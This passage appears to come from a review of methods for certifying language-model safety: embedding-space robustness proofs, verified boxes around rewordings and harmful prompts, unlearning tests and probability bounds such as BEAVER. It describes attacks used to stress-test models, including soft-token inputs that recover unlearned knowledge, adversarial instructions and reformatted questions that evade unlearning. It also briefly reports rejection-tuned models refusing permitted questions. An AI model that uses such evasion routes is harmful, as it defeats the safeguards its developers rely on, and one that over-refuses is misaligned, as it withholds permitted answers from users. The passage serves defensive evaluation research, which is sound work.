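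The next-token result comes closest to describing what a model writes. When comparing only the 20 most likely tokens, the method could show in 90% of cases that the top token stays the most likely. Across the full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it could show this in only 40% of cases, because Zhang and colleagues use a much cruder bound for the remaining tokens.

Only the first-layer results rest on formulas alone. In every other row, the error term depends on how much the slopes of the earlier layers can change within the ball. Zhang and colleagues estimate this from sampled points (30 in the attention experiments) and enlarge the estimate to be safe. For GPT-2's next token, they first multiplied the estimate by 1.5, but an attack changed the prediction for two inputs that the method had certified, so they raised the factor to 2. After that, no attack contradicted a certificate in 450 checks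 of final outputs, 300 on BERT-tiny and 150 on GPT-2 small.

This testing is encouraging, but it does not make the method sound. Zhang and colleagues reply that a provable limit on the error exists, and that on a small synthetic model their estimates never exceeded 1.33% of it. But the certificates use the estimates, not the limit, and an estimate can be far below a valid upper limit and still be lower than the true error. On the same synthetic model, at one radius in the fourth layer, the method certified the top token in 85% of cases, even though the token had survived attacks in at most 80%.

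The first-layer results also have a problem, because some of the certificates are false. On GPT-2 small, at a radius of 0.001, the method certified the second property, the minimum attention on chosen tokens, in 95.4% of cases, but the attack found no violation in only 89.0%. At 0.005, the figures were 85.4% and 44.8%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack finds perturbations that break the property in cases their method certified. The top-token figures for GPT-2 show no such contradiction and are more credible.

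### How far it is to the next token

To judge how large these balls are, Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary to its nearest neighbour. The smallest distance is 0.030 and the median is 0.106. A radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is therefore 3% to 7% of the smallest distance and 1% to 2% of the median. By the condition above, a ball of this size contains no text except the original.

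Zhang and colleagues certified that BERT-tiny's sentiment label stays the same throughout the ball for 95 of 100 short texts, which gives the 95% in the table. No other point in those balls corresponds to text anyone can type, so the experiment reveals no more about how the model treats other wordings than running the model on the 100 texts would. The five failures don't identify a wording that the model gets wrong either.

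The certificates are useful whether or not the ball contains other text. They cover small errors in the stored vectors, such as those from rounding them to fewer digits, though not rounding in later layers. They can also help interpretability researchers distinguish attention heads that look alike on single inputs. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to repeated words. Using a radius of 0.0005 on 60 prompts with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues certified the top token of one head on every prompt and that of the other head on only one.

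Reaching the nearest neighbour of a typical BERT-tiny token would take a radius of about 0.106, more than 50 times the 0.002 in the table. Better proofs alone may not get there. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the certified share for the top token falls from 70.2% at 0.001 to 9.6% at 0.005, but the attack's upper limit also falls, to 24.6%. In at least three quarters of the cases, then, the property is false within the larger ball, and no verifier could prove it. (Zhang and colleagues did not measure token distances for GPT-2, so these radii have no calibration of their own.)

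A developer could train the model with a limit on how steeply its output changes as the embeddings change, so that guarantees can be proved for larger balls. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* objects that such limits depend on distances between vectors, while a language model has to compute a function of strings. Two tokens can have nearby embeddings and still require different answers. Limits on steepness also prevent an attention head from switching sharply from one token to another, which the model needs for step-by-step procedures.

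### A region around five paraphrases

Zhang and colleagues also tried regions that do contain several texts. They took five paraphrases with the same number of tokens and, for each position, averaged the five vectors to get a centre m. The region at that position consists of the points

m + α₁(x₁ − m) + … + α₅(x₅ − m),

where x₁ to x₅ are the five vectors and each α again lies between −1 and 1. Setting one α to 1 and the others to 0 gives one of the paraphrases, so the region includes all five, along with every blend of them and many points beyond. It can be up to 3,500 times as wide as the calibrated ball.

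They did this for three sets of paraphrases in the first layer of BERT-tiny. Within the small balls, both attention heads passed nearly every check. Within the paraphrase regions, the certified share for the top token was 43% to 57% for one head and 0% to 57% for the other. The certified share for the minimum attention on chosen tokens was 71% for the first head and 14% to 71% for the second. This kind of method can therefore prove something about a region that spans real differences in wording, at least in the first layer of a very small model.

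These certificates cover attention, and Zhang and colleagues report none for the model's output over the same regions. Running the model on all five paraphrases would be quicker and give exact answers, so the proof adds something about text only if the region contains other sentences. Zhang and colleagues did not count such sentences, and whether there are any is the main question for regions fitted to groups of sentences.

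### A region that holds the whole vocabulary

At the other extreme, a box can contain the embedding of every vocabulary token at every position, so that it covers all prompts of that length. Proofs over this box get harder with each layer.

Ataei measured how quickly the bounds for a single attention head in GPT-2 small loosen as the radius grows, with the radius expressed as a share of the length of the vectors the head reads. At a radius of 1%, the bounds typically allowed the attention weight of the least certain token to vary by a factor of about 14. At 2%, the factor was about 190. CROWN's bound on the head's output at 1% typically differed from the worst case Ataei could find by more than twice the output's entire range, and interval bounds differed from it by 19 times the range. A box around the whole vocabulary has to stretch from any token to any other, so its radius is comparable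 to the length of the vectors. At that radius, the bounds allow the head to attend to any token.

A better algorithm cannot fix this in every case. Ataei proves that for tokens in boxes, once a score can move by some constant between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always get within 1/200 of the output's range unless P = NP. Part of the difficulty comes from the boxes, which include all the points between tokens. If each position instead has a list of permitted tokens, the worst case is easy to compute for a single head, though not for two, as Feng and Stiller showed.

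Layer normalization follows attention. A verifier that uses plain intervals has to divide by a standard deviation whose lower bound is close to zero, which in BERT-tiny produced bounds about 10^15 wide. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that, before any final rescaling, the entries of a normalized vector have a mean of zero and squares that add up to at most d. No entry can then exceed √(d − 1), which is about 27.7 for GPT-2 small. This bound holds for every possible input, so it gives no information about a particular region, though they consider it an advantage that it does not depend on the radius or the number of layers. In a model with 265,000 parameters, their output bounds were 233 wide at a radius of 0.01 and 234 wide at a radius of 0.1. A verifier with only such bounds can rule out hardly any next tokens.

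Splitting the box into smaller boxes tightens the bounds but can produce too many boxes to check. Ten tokens with 768 numbers each make 7,680 ranges, and cutting each range in half once gives 2^7,680 boxes, or about 10^2,312. There are only about 10^47 prompts of ten GPT-2 tokens. A good verifier would choose its splits more carefully, but it would still start with a search space much larger than the list of prompts it was meant to avoid checking one by one.

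Even a perfect verifier might not return a proof, because the property may not hold everywhere in the box. Unless the permitted length is too short, the box includes prompts that contain a dangerous text and ask the model to repeat it. It also includes points that match no text, and the property has to hold for those too.

### Points that match no text

Nearly all points in embedding space match no token. A vector with 768 entries of 16 bits each can take about 10^3,700 values, of which at most 50,257 belong to tokens in GPT-2 small. A proof over a region therefore establishes more than a claim about prompts requires. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it may be a point that nobody can reach by typing, and the claim about prompts could still be true.

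Researchers have often tried to turn such points back into text. The obvious method, described in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) reports that a continuous prompt that works well performs significantly worse after this translation. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a few optimised vectors at the end of a prompt made a model answer in German, but the nearest tokens produced no German answers. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites earlier work that found that optimised vectors do not resemble the vocabulary's embeddings.

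A counterexample in embedding space is not necessarily harmless, even if the nearest tokens don't reproduce its effect. A quite different string may have the same effect, and finding it takes a separate search over tokens. From the counterexample alone, a developer learns that the proof failed but little about whether a dangerous prompt exists.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that researchers have used optimised continuous inputs to recover supposedly unlearned knowledge from models with public weights. People who run a model themselves can feed it any vectors they like, whereas someone using a chatbot through a website can enter only text. A certificate limited to text would therefore be too weak for a model with public weights. One for a region of embedding space comes closer to sufficient, but it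 would still fall short because anyone with the weights can also retrain the model or change the vectors in a later layer.

Getting a model to produce knowledge with these inputs is also poor evidence that it has kept that knowledge. Chen and colleagues tested facts about invented authors on models that had learned them, models that had learned and then unlearned them, and models that had never seen them. In all three groups, about three optimised vectors were enough on average to make a model produce the facts. A single vector could make a model produce 150 random characters, which it cannot have memorised. The experimenters choose the target text and optimise the input until the model produces it, so the information can come from the input. An inability claim that covered every possible vector would therefore be false even for a model that had never learned anything dangerous.

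## Regions built from paraphrases and known harmful prompts

A small ball around one prompt usually contains no other text, and a box around the whole vocabulary is too large to verify. Researchers can instead build a region from many wordings of one question, or from many prompts known to be harmful. They map each sentence to a vector, as Zhang and colleagues did with five paraphrases, then draw a shape around the vectors and try to prove that a classifier gives every point in it the same label. A successful proof covers the collected sentences and any others whose vectors fall inside the shape. Its value depends on how many others there are and whether their meanings fit the label.

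### Boxes around rewordings

Casadio and colleagues built a tool called ANTONIO for this purpose and tried it on two tasks. The first is recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, because some proposed laws would require an honest answer. The dataset contains 6,800 sentences, such as "I'm a man, what about you?", half of which call for disclosure. The second is recognising medical questions, which a chatbot might have to decline. That dataset has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 others.

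ANTONIO generates variants of each question. It uses simple rules to insert, delete or swap letters and to repeat, delete or reorder words, and it uses language models to rephrase whole sentences. An encoder turns every version into a vector, and a small classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence as input.

ANTONIO draws a box around the vectors because their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, would take too long to compute. Constructing the hull takes on the order of q^(m/2) steps for q sentences with m numbers each, or about 10^18 steps for 17 sentences with 30 numbers each. A box aligned with the original axes is mostly empty when the points lie along a diagonal, so the tool first rotates the axes to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most.

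The program also uses the boxes to train the classifier. It takes a point in a box, moves it step by step in the direction that increases the classifier's error, pulls it back if it leaves the box, and trains the classifier to label that point correctly. For boxes around medical questions with changed letters, training inside boxes raised the share that a verifier could prove from 64% to as much as 82%, while merely adding the rewordings to the training data lowered it to 37%.

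### How many other sentences the boxes contain

Casadio and colleagues measure the embedding gap with two figures, which they report alongside the share of regions proved. One is the share of rewordings that fall inside the regions. The other, which they call embedding error, is the share of regions that contain a sentence from the wrong class.

The table shows their results for an ordinarily trained classifier and ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation. The rewordings in each box came from changing words in the robot questions and from running the medical questions through Polyjuice, a rephrasing model.

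| Region | Robot: proved | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cube around each question (±0.005) | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Larger cube around each question (±0.05) | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around each question's rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around the whole class, trimmed to exclude known negatives | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

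The small cubes are easy to verify, but those for medical questions contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. On medical questions, boxes around rewordings contain about as many rewordings as the larger cubes do, and the verifier verifies ten times as many boxes as larger cubes.

Part of that advantage comes from a weak verifier. With the complete verifier Marabou and training inside the regions, Casadio and colleagues verified up to 45% of the boxes for robot questions and 82% for medical questions. The share of larger cubes verified also rose, to 18% and 63%. α,β-CROWN reached 88% on the medical boxes.

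The table counts rewordings inside any region, whether or not the region was verified. Casadio and colleagues report the share inside verified boxes, which is more useful, for an experiment that added rephrasings from the chatbot Vicuna. That share was 70.6% for medical questions (10,964 rewordings) and 21.65% for robot questions (9,530 rewordings).

These two figures probably overstate how many new wordings the boxes would catch. They imply totals of about 15,530 and 44,010, which match the numbers of rewordings that Casadio and colleagues generated from the training questions to draw the boxes. A box always contains the sentences used to draw it, so if the same sentences were also used to test the boxes, the figures mostly restate how many boxes the verifier could prove. The share of sentences caught is in fact close to the share of boxes proved, with ratios between 0.95 and 1.19. The 47.67%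 in the table is better evidence because most of those 144,500 rewordings must not have been used to draw the boxes, though the same kinds of rules produced them.

At most 0.09% of the boxes, or about three, contained a sentence with a different meaning, and this happened only for the robot questions. For example, "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?", landed in a box meant for questions about being a robot. Such an error would make a filter refuse a prompt unnecessarily if the boxes define dangerous prompts, and could let a dangerous prompt through if they define safe ones. The rate reflects only the sentences that Casadio and colleagues tried, which were all rewordings of one set of negative examples.

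They propose placing a small verified classifier in front of a language model to send sensitive questions to a system with fixed answers. They also suggest checking whether a question falls inside a verified box, in addition to running the classifier. This second check can't catch anything the classifier misses, because the proof shows that the classifier flags every point in the box. The certificate does let a developer know, before anyone types them, that the classifier will flag a whole group of sentences.

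### Boxes around known harmful prompts

AI companies screen prompts with guardrail classifiers, which are often language models themselves and far larger than the classifiers in ANTONIO. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, make verification feasible by checking only the last step. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a prompt into a vector x of d numbers, and its last layer computes the score

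f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b),

where the w's and b are fixed numbers and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number z into one between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

Because σ increases with z, the score in a box is lowest where z is lowest. The interval rule for a linear layer finds that point exactly by taking the lower limit of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper limit of each with a negative weight.

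Suppose that z = 2x₁ − x₂ and the threshold is 0.5, so the classifier flags a prompt if z is above zero. Three known harmful prompts have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Their z values are 1, 2 and 3, so the classifier flags them all. The smallest upright box around them runs from 1 to 3 in both coordinates. In that box, z is lowest at (1, 3), where it is −1 and the score is 0.27, so the proof fails at a corner where there is no known prompt. The smallest box turned by 45 degrees that contains all three prompts is just the line segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The lowest z on that segment is 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so the proof succeeds.

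For the real classifiers, Kezins and colleagues used 10,000 harmful examples from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. They first drew one rotated box around the vectors for all the examples, then tried a separate box around each cluster of similar vectors. Both versions contained a counterexample for all three classifiers at both thresholds they tried. They report the clustered version as a whole, so some individual clusters may have passed.

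The result for the single boxes did not require a verifier, because a box that contains a harmful prompt the classifier misses can never pass. Among the 10,000 examples, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against main thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. Kezins and colleagues cite these missed prompts to show that the counterexamples are not just a product of the box's shape. The classifiers do make real mistakes on these prompts, but ordinary testing is enough to find them.

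Testing would also have been enough if the classifiers had caught every example. Since z is a weighted sum of the coordinates, its lowest value over the convex hull always occurs at one of the collected prompts. Running the classifier on all 10,000 prompts therefore shows whether it catches every point in the hull. A box adds only the space between the hull and the box's corners.

### Whether the boxes represent harm

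Kezins and colleagues tested how well the boxes capture harmful prompts in general by building them from 9,900 examples and checking them against 100 other harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of the new harmful prompts, although the classifier itself flagged all 100. Using many smaller boxes raised the boxes' recall to 28% at most.

They conclude that Llama's representations of harm are spread over a vast area, but the number of dimensions may explain much of the result. If a new prompt comes from the same source as the 9,900 old ones, it has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside their range in any given coordinate. If the coordinates were independent, a box would contain about 86% of new prompts for GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, and about 44% for Llama, which has 4,096. The measured figures were 83% and 23%, so GPT-2's result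 is close to the prediction, and dispersion would have to explain only part of Llama's.

GPT-2's box has the opposite fault. Its precision was 56%, so it also included many harmless prompts. A perfect classifier would let those prompts through and therefore fail this specification, which requires it to flag every point in the box.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a probability distribution, a mixture of bell curves fitted to the harmful vectors. A weighted sum of normally distributed coordinates is itself normally distributed, so each curve c gives z a known mean m_c and standard deviation s_c. The probability that a harmful prompt drawn from the mixture is flagged is

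Σ π_c [1 − Φ((t − m_c)/s_c)],

where π_c is the share of curve c in the mixture, t is the value of z at the threshold, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a.

The formula gave 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. With a lower threshold, chosen so that the classifier caught all 100 harmful test prompts, the figures were 98%, 80% and 100%. (Llama's two thresholds are the same.)

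These coverage figures are exact for the fitted curves, but nobody has shown that harmful prompts follow such curves. At its main threshold, BERT flagged 86 of the 100 harmful test prompts, far more than the computed 55%. At the lower threshold of 0.13, its computed coverage is 100%, although one of the 10,000 known prompts scores 0.070, below the threshold. For Llama, the calculation had to ignore correlations between coordinates because 10,000 examples are too few to estimate them all.

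The certificates do not cover the layers that turn a prompt into a vector. An attacker would look for a wording that those layers place outside the box, and verifying the last layer cannot show whether one exists. Kezins and colleagues also consider it impossible to turn a counterexample back into text, because a single vector condenses the whole prompt. They therefore cannot use a counterexample to produce a new sentence for testing or training.

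A more basic limit for inability claims is that no certificate covers kinds of harm missing from the examples. Kezins and colleagues mention misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge as one such kind. A developer could add examples of it, but would have to know what forms the requests might take.

### When the question takes another form

Experiments on unlearning show how much a prompt's form can matter. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made two language models forget facts about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. They tested each model with plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions and questions to be answered one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions covered the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the character-by-character questions covered the same facts as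 the plain questions.

They compared several ways of unlearning. Rejection tuning trains the model to refuse questions about the person. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign lower probability to ordinary text about the person. The table shows the average probability that Llama 3 8B gave to the correct answer.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
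|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Rejection tuning | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% | 34.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% |
| Concept redirection | 13.1% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 30.3% |

Rejection tuning reduced the probability by 58.12% on plain questions, which resemble its training examples, but by 5.67% on multiple-choice questions. It also reduced correct answers by 48% on plain questions about things the model was supposed to remember, so the model had partly learned to refuse questions of that form. Gradient ascent carried over well to fill-in-the-blank prompts, where the answer consists of the words it had suppressed, but poorly to prompts where the model has to output a letter such as "A" or spell the answer out. On the other model, Mistral 7B, gradient ascent reduced the probability by 42.50% on plain questions and by 3.04% on multiple-choice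 questions.

Ye and colleagues propose concept redirection, which changes one layer so that the model treats the person as someone else, for example Stephen King as Donald Trump. It did best on all four forms with Llama and disturbed other knowledge much less, but the correct option in multiple-choice questions still had a probability of 54%.

These are facts about celebrities, and hazardous knowledge may behave differently. But the questions were simple ones any user might ask, and Ye and colleagues deliberately left out stronger attacks.

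The experiment suggests that a certificate over a region built from rewordings of plain questions could miss question formats that still elicit the knowledge. A program asked to rephrase "When was Stephen King born?" will probably return other plain questions rather than a multiple-choice question with four years. The output property also has to change with the format. A proof that the model never writes "1947" would still hold if the model answered "A" when option A is 1947. The oracle, the fixed test for violations, therefore needs the question as input along with the response.

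### Who decides what belongs in the set

Building these regions requires a person or a program to judge which prompts belong together, and none of the judges used so far is reliable. When Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", it returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. It also rephrased a question about a missed period as a request for help finding a lost object.

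They therefore tried to filter out bad rewordings by keeping a sentence only if its vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the original's. The share of sentences kept depends on the encoder. Of the same 12,223 Vicuna rewordings of robot questions, filtering with their smallest encoder kept 67% and with their largest 82%. The method is also circular, because the encoder used to measure whether two sentences are alike also determines where the region lies.

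Two human annotators examined 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences and often disagreed about which rewordings changed the label. Their agreement on labels across all pairs was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Vicuna's versions of the robot questions, one judged that 78% kept their label and the other 70%. Casadio and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the task, since it is unclear which questions require a chatbot to disclose what it is.

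Verifying the encoder that judges similarity would not remove the problem. A proof that it always places sentences with the same meaning close together would need a definition of "the same meaning", which somebody would have to defend. Casadio and colleagues see no hope of a perfect encoder, because no program can compute similarity of meaning in general.

For an inability claim, prompts should be grouped by the help their answers give more than by their meaning. A request for a complete laboratory procedure and a series of innocent-sounding questions about its steps mean different things, but the answers may give the same help. To group such prompts, a judge would need to know which answers are dangerous in combination, which takes more expertise in the subject than in language.

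A developer can reply that the judge doesn't have to be perfect if others can check its work. The developer can publish the collected prompts, the encoder, the boxes, and the measured rates of missed rewordings and wrong inclusions. An auditor who thinks a prompt is missing can then run it through the encoder and see whether it falls inside a verified box. If it doesn't, the developer can add it, along with its multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank versions, and run the verifier again. Wrong inclusions are also tolerable in a filter for dangerous prompts. This is a good reply to the demand for a perfect definition of meaning, and it gives outsiders something more definite to correct than a report that a red team found no working attack.

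However, extending the set makes the boxes larger and harder to verify. In ANTONIO's experiments, the verifier proved nothing about the single box around a whole class. The published rates also describe rewordings from particular programs, while an attacker could use the same published encoder to search for a dangerous request outside every box. With boxes like Llama's, the search would be short, since 77 of the 100 new harmful prompts fell outside the single box even though nobody had tried to evade it.

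## Probability bounds for one prompt and for a sample of prompts

A certificate for a region must hold for every prompt in it, and most attempted proofs about large models have failed because of this requirement. Certifying a probability is easier, but two probabilities matter for an inability claim. The first is the chance that a model gives a bad response to a single fixed prompt. The second is the share of prompts in a stated collection for which that chance is high. Ideal unlearning requires the first probability to be at most ε for every prompt, so bounding it for one prompt establishes the claim only for that prompt. A bound on the second covers many prompts at once but allows exceptions.

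### Exact bounds for one prompt

The exact probability of any response is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Adding up these products for all the responses that an oracle accepts would give the probability P that the model responds safely. Nobody can compute the full sum, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10^166 responses of 32 tokens. But a few responses often account for much of the probability, so *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) examines the most likely responses first and tracks how much probability remains unexamined. The results below come from a later revision of the paper.

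BEAVER builds a tree of the ways in which a response can begin, known as a token trie. The root is the empty beginning, each branch adds one token, and the probability of a node is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. The leaves of the tree at any moment form the frontier. Some leaves are complete responses that the oracle has accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved. The probabilities of all the leaves add up to one, so

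total accepted ≤ P ≤ 1 − total rejected.

At each step, BEAVER takes the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. If the leaf is a complete response, the oracle checks it. If not, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token and adds a new leaf for each token.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens: "no", "Bob" and a marker that ends the response. The model should not reveal that Bob wrote a certain letter, so the oracle rejects every response that contains "Bob".

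| Step | Leaf chosen | Probability | What BEAVER does | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty beginning | 1.00 | Expands it into "no" (0.70), "Bob" (0.20) and end (0.10) | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "no" | 0.70 | Expands it into "no" + end (0.56), "no Bob" (0.07) and "no no" (0.07) | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "no" + end | 0.56 | Oracle accepts | 0.56 to 1 |
| 4 | "Bob" | 0.20 | Expands it into "Bob" + end (0.18), "Bob no" (0.01) and "Bob Bob" (0.01) | 0.56 to 1 |
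| 5 | "Bob" + end | 0.18 | Oracle rejects | 0.56 to 0.82 |
| 6 | end | 0.10 | Oracle accepts the empty response | 0.66 to 0.82 |

Four unresolved leaves remain, and their total probability of 0.16 is the gap between the bounds. After running the model three times, we have proved that it names Bob with a probability between 18% and 34%. The bounds would have been valid at whichever step BEAVER stopped. Because no later token can undo the mention of Bob, BEAVER can instead reject "Bob" and "no Bob" as soon as they appear, which narrows the range to between 27% and 34% after only two runs.

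The user sets a tolerance, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above it. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the likeliest leaf first reaches any tolerance in the fewest possible runs, because a continuation is never more likely than its beginning and every method must therefore expand all the beginnings above the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.001, there are fewer than 1,000 such beginnings of each length, so 32-token responses need fewer than 32,000 runs, however large the vocabulary. However, many leaves below the tolerance can still add up to a large gap.

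### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts per task. In the privacy task, the prompt lists five people's email addresses, and the model has to supply a sixth person's. A response counts as a violation if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron. In the coding task, the model continues a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and a rule-based detector checks the result. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence, and a classifier scores the text. Each request comes with adversarial instructions that push the model toward a violation. Responses are limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others.

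BEAVER defines a prompt as risky if the model violates the oracle with a probability above 10%. On toxicity, it certified 969 of 1,500 cases as risky, 7.6 times as many as a method based on sampling, and ran the models less than a quarter as often. On insecure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many cases as sampling did. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many model runs. BEAVER took about two minutes for each code or toxicity prompt.

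The sampling method in this comparison is unusual because it draws whole responses and, like BEAVER, adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones it has seen, so drawing the same response twice adds nothing. Ordinary statistics would settle many of these prompts with fewer runs of the model. For Gemma-3-12B, toxic continuations had at least 68% of the probability on average. If the true rate were 10% or less, seven or more of ten sampled responses would be toxic less than once in 100,000 times. Ten responses take at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER used an average of 595. The factor of 7.6 is therefore an advantage over other methods that must provide certainty, and most users could accept an error rate of one in 100,000.

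An inability claim requires certificates of safety, and BEAVER improves on sampling less for these than for certificates of risk. On toxicity prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER certified 93 prompts as risky, compared with 4 for sampling, but 74 as safe, compared with 64 for sampling. A prompt counts as safe here even if one response in ten is a violation. Certifying much lower rates is infeasible. For Qwen3-4B on the coding task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 28 times as many runs but narrowed the average gap between the bounds only from 0.39 to 0.15. If that trend continued, a gap of one in a million would take about 10^22 runs for a single prompt.

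Even a refusal can be hard to certify. For toxicity prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning that some models write before they answer, then computed probability bounds for the answer that would follow. In 301 cases, the reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking included a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified only one of the resulting answers as safe and nine as risky, and left 291 undecided. A refusal can be worded in many ways, each with a tiny probability, so most of the total probability stays unresolved. Longer responses make this worse, and usable instructions for a weapon would be much longer than 32 tokens.

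The method also needs the model's token probabilities. Developers can therefore use it on their own models, and anyone can use it on open models, but customers who see only text cannot. Its bounds apply at temperature 1, where software draws tokens with exactly the probabilities the model computes. A lower temperature favours the likelier tokens, so different bounds would apply.

### Searching for rare harmful responses

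If a harmful response has a probability of one in a million, BEAVER will probably stop before reaching it. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree but look for harm first. They run examples of harmful and harmless responses through the model and compute the average difference in its internal activity, which gives a direction in the model's internal space that tends to accompany harmful text. Their search favours response beginnings that are likely and close to that direction. Whenever the oracle flags a beginning, the search adds that beginning's probability to a running total. They assume that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows, so the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm. A misleading direction would make the search less productive, but the total would still be a valid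 lower bound.

In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and used an oracle that flags any response naming one of three chemicals. With about 1,000 generated tokens at temperature 1, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and could show only that the probability of one was at most 5.2%, with 95% confidence. The search proved that the probability was at least four in ten million. For a question about robbing a bank, at temperature 0.4, it proved a probability of at least 1.3 in a million, which refutes any claim that the model's chance of harm is below one in a million for every prompt. If the true probability for that question is close to the proven bound, sampling would take about 750,000 responses on average to produce one harmful response.

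Other bounds are too small to matter in practice. For Microsoft's Phi-4 at temperature 0.4, the search proved a lower bound of 4 × 10^−34, which confirms only that the probability isn't zero. The oracle is also crude. It flagged one response that lists the explosive, under its chemical name, as one of its own ingredients.

Wadhwa and colleagues built a version of this search and gave it the same budget as BEAVER. Of 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, the search certified 20 as risky and BEAVER certified 47. The search could not certify any prompt as safe because it provides no upper bound on harm. However, the comparison used a 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events. A fair test would also include prompts where the harmful responses lie far down in the tree, since BEAVER reaches those last.

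### Unlearned knowledge that returns under sampling

Tests of unlearning mostly use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token and so gives the same answer each time it is asked a question. If a supposedly forgotten fact appears in 1% of sampled answers, greedy decoding will usually miss it, but someone who samples 128 answers has a 72% chance of seeing it at least once.

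*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) demonstrates the problem on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the unlearning had worked, but sampling produced correct answers that the greedy test had missed. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the chance of a correct answer exceeded 10%. This does not prove that the chance itself was high, because a small sample also raises the bound.

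*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures how leakage grows with the number of answers. With a yes-or-no test of whether an answer reveals the fact, leak@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers reveals it, averaged over the questions. The table shows results at temperature 1 for Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. NPO is a widely used unlearning method. RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples answers during training and adds the ones that leak to the material the model should forget.

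| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the authors, no unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Never trained on the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

In the last row, a model that had never seen the authors still answered most questions correctly within 128 attempts, so much of what looks like leakage in the other rows must be guessing. An example from another benchmark is the question of which number replaced bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. Three unlearned models wrote irrelevant text under greedy decoding, but each produced 669 within 64 samples. A model trained without the article also did, presumably because 669 is an easy guess.

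NPO's 74.5% at 128 answers is therefore best read as 12 percentage points above the result for a model that never knew the answer, which is still a failure but a much smaller one. RULE's model has the opposite problem, giving the right answer far less often than a model that never knew it. A developer who aims to keep a secret may want this. But the model seems to have learned to avoid certain answers, and if a question has only a few possible answers, the one it avoids could reveal the secret.

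Reisizadeh and colleagues also used biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. A model unlearned with a method called RMU leaked more as they sampled more answers from it. A model unlearned with another method, NPO, did not leak, but its answers were gibberish.

### Bounds from random draws

When a collection of prompts is too large to check in full, one can test a random sample and bound the share of the collection that fails. The usual method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works for any yes-or-no outcome as long as the draws are independent. It gives a range of failure rates compatible with the sample. The range excludes higher rates because they would make so few failures too unlikely, and lower rates because they would make so many too unlikely. At 95% confidence, the range misses the true rate in at most 5% of repeated samples.

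The calculation is simple when nothing fails. If the true failure rate is p, then n draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

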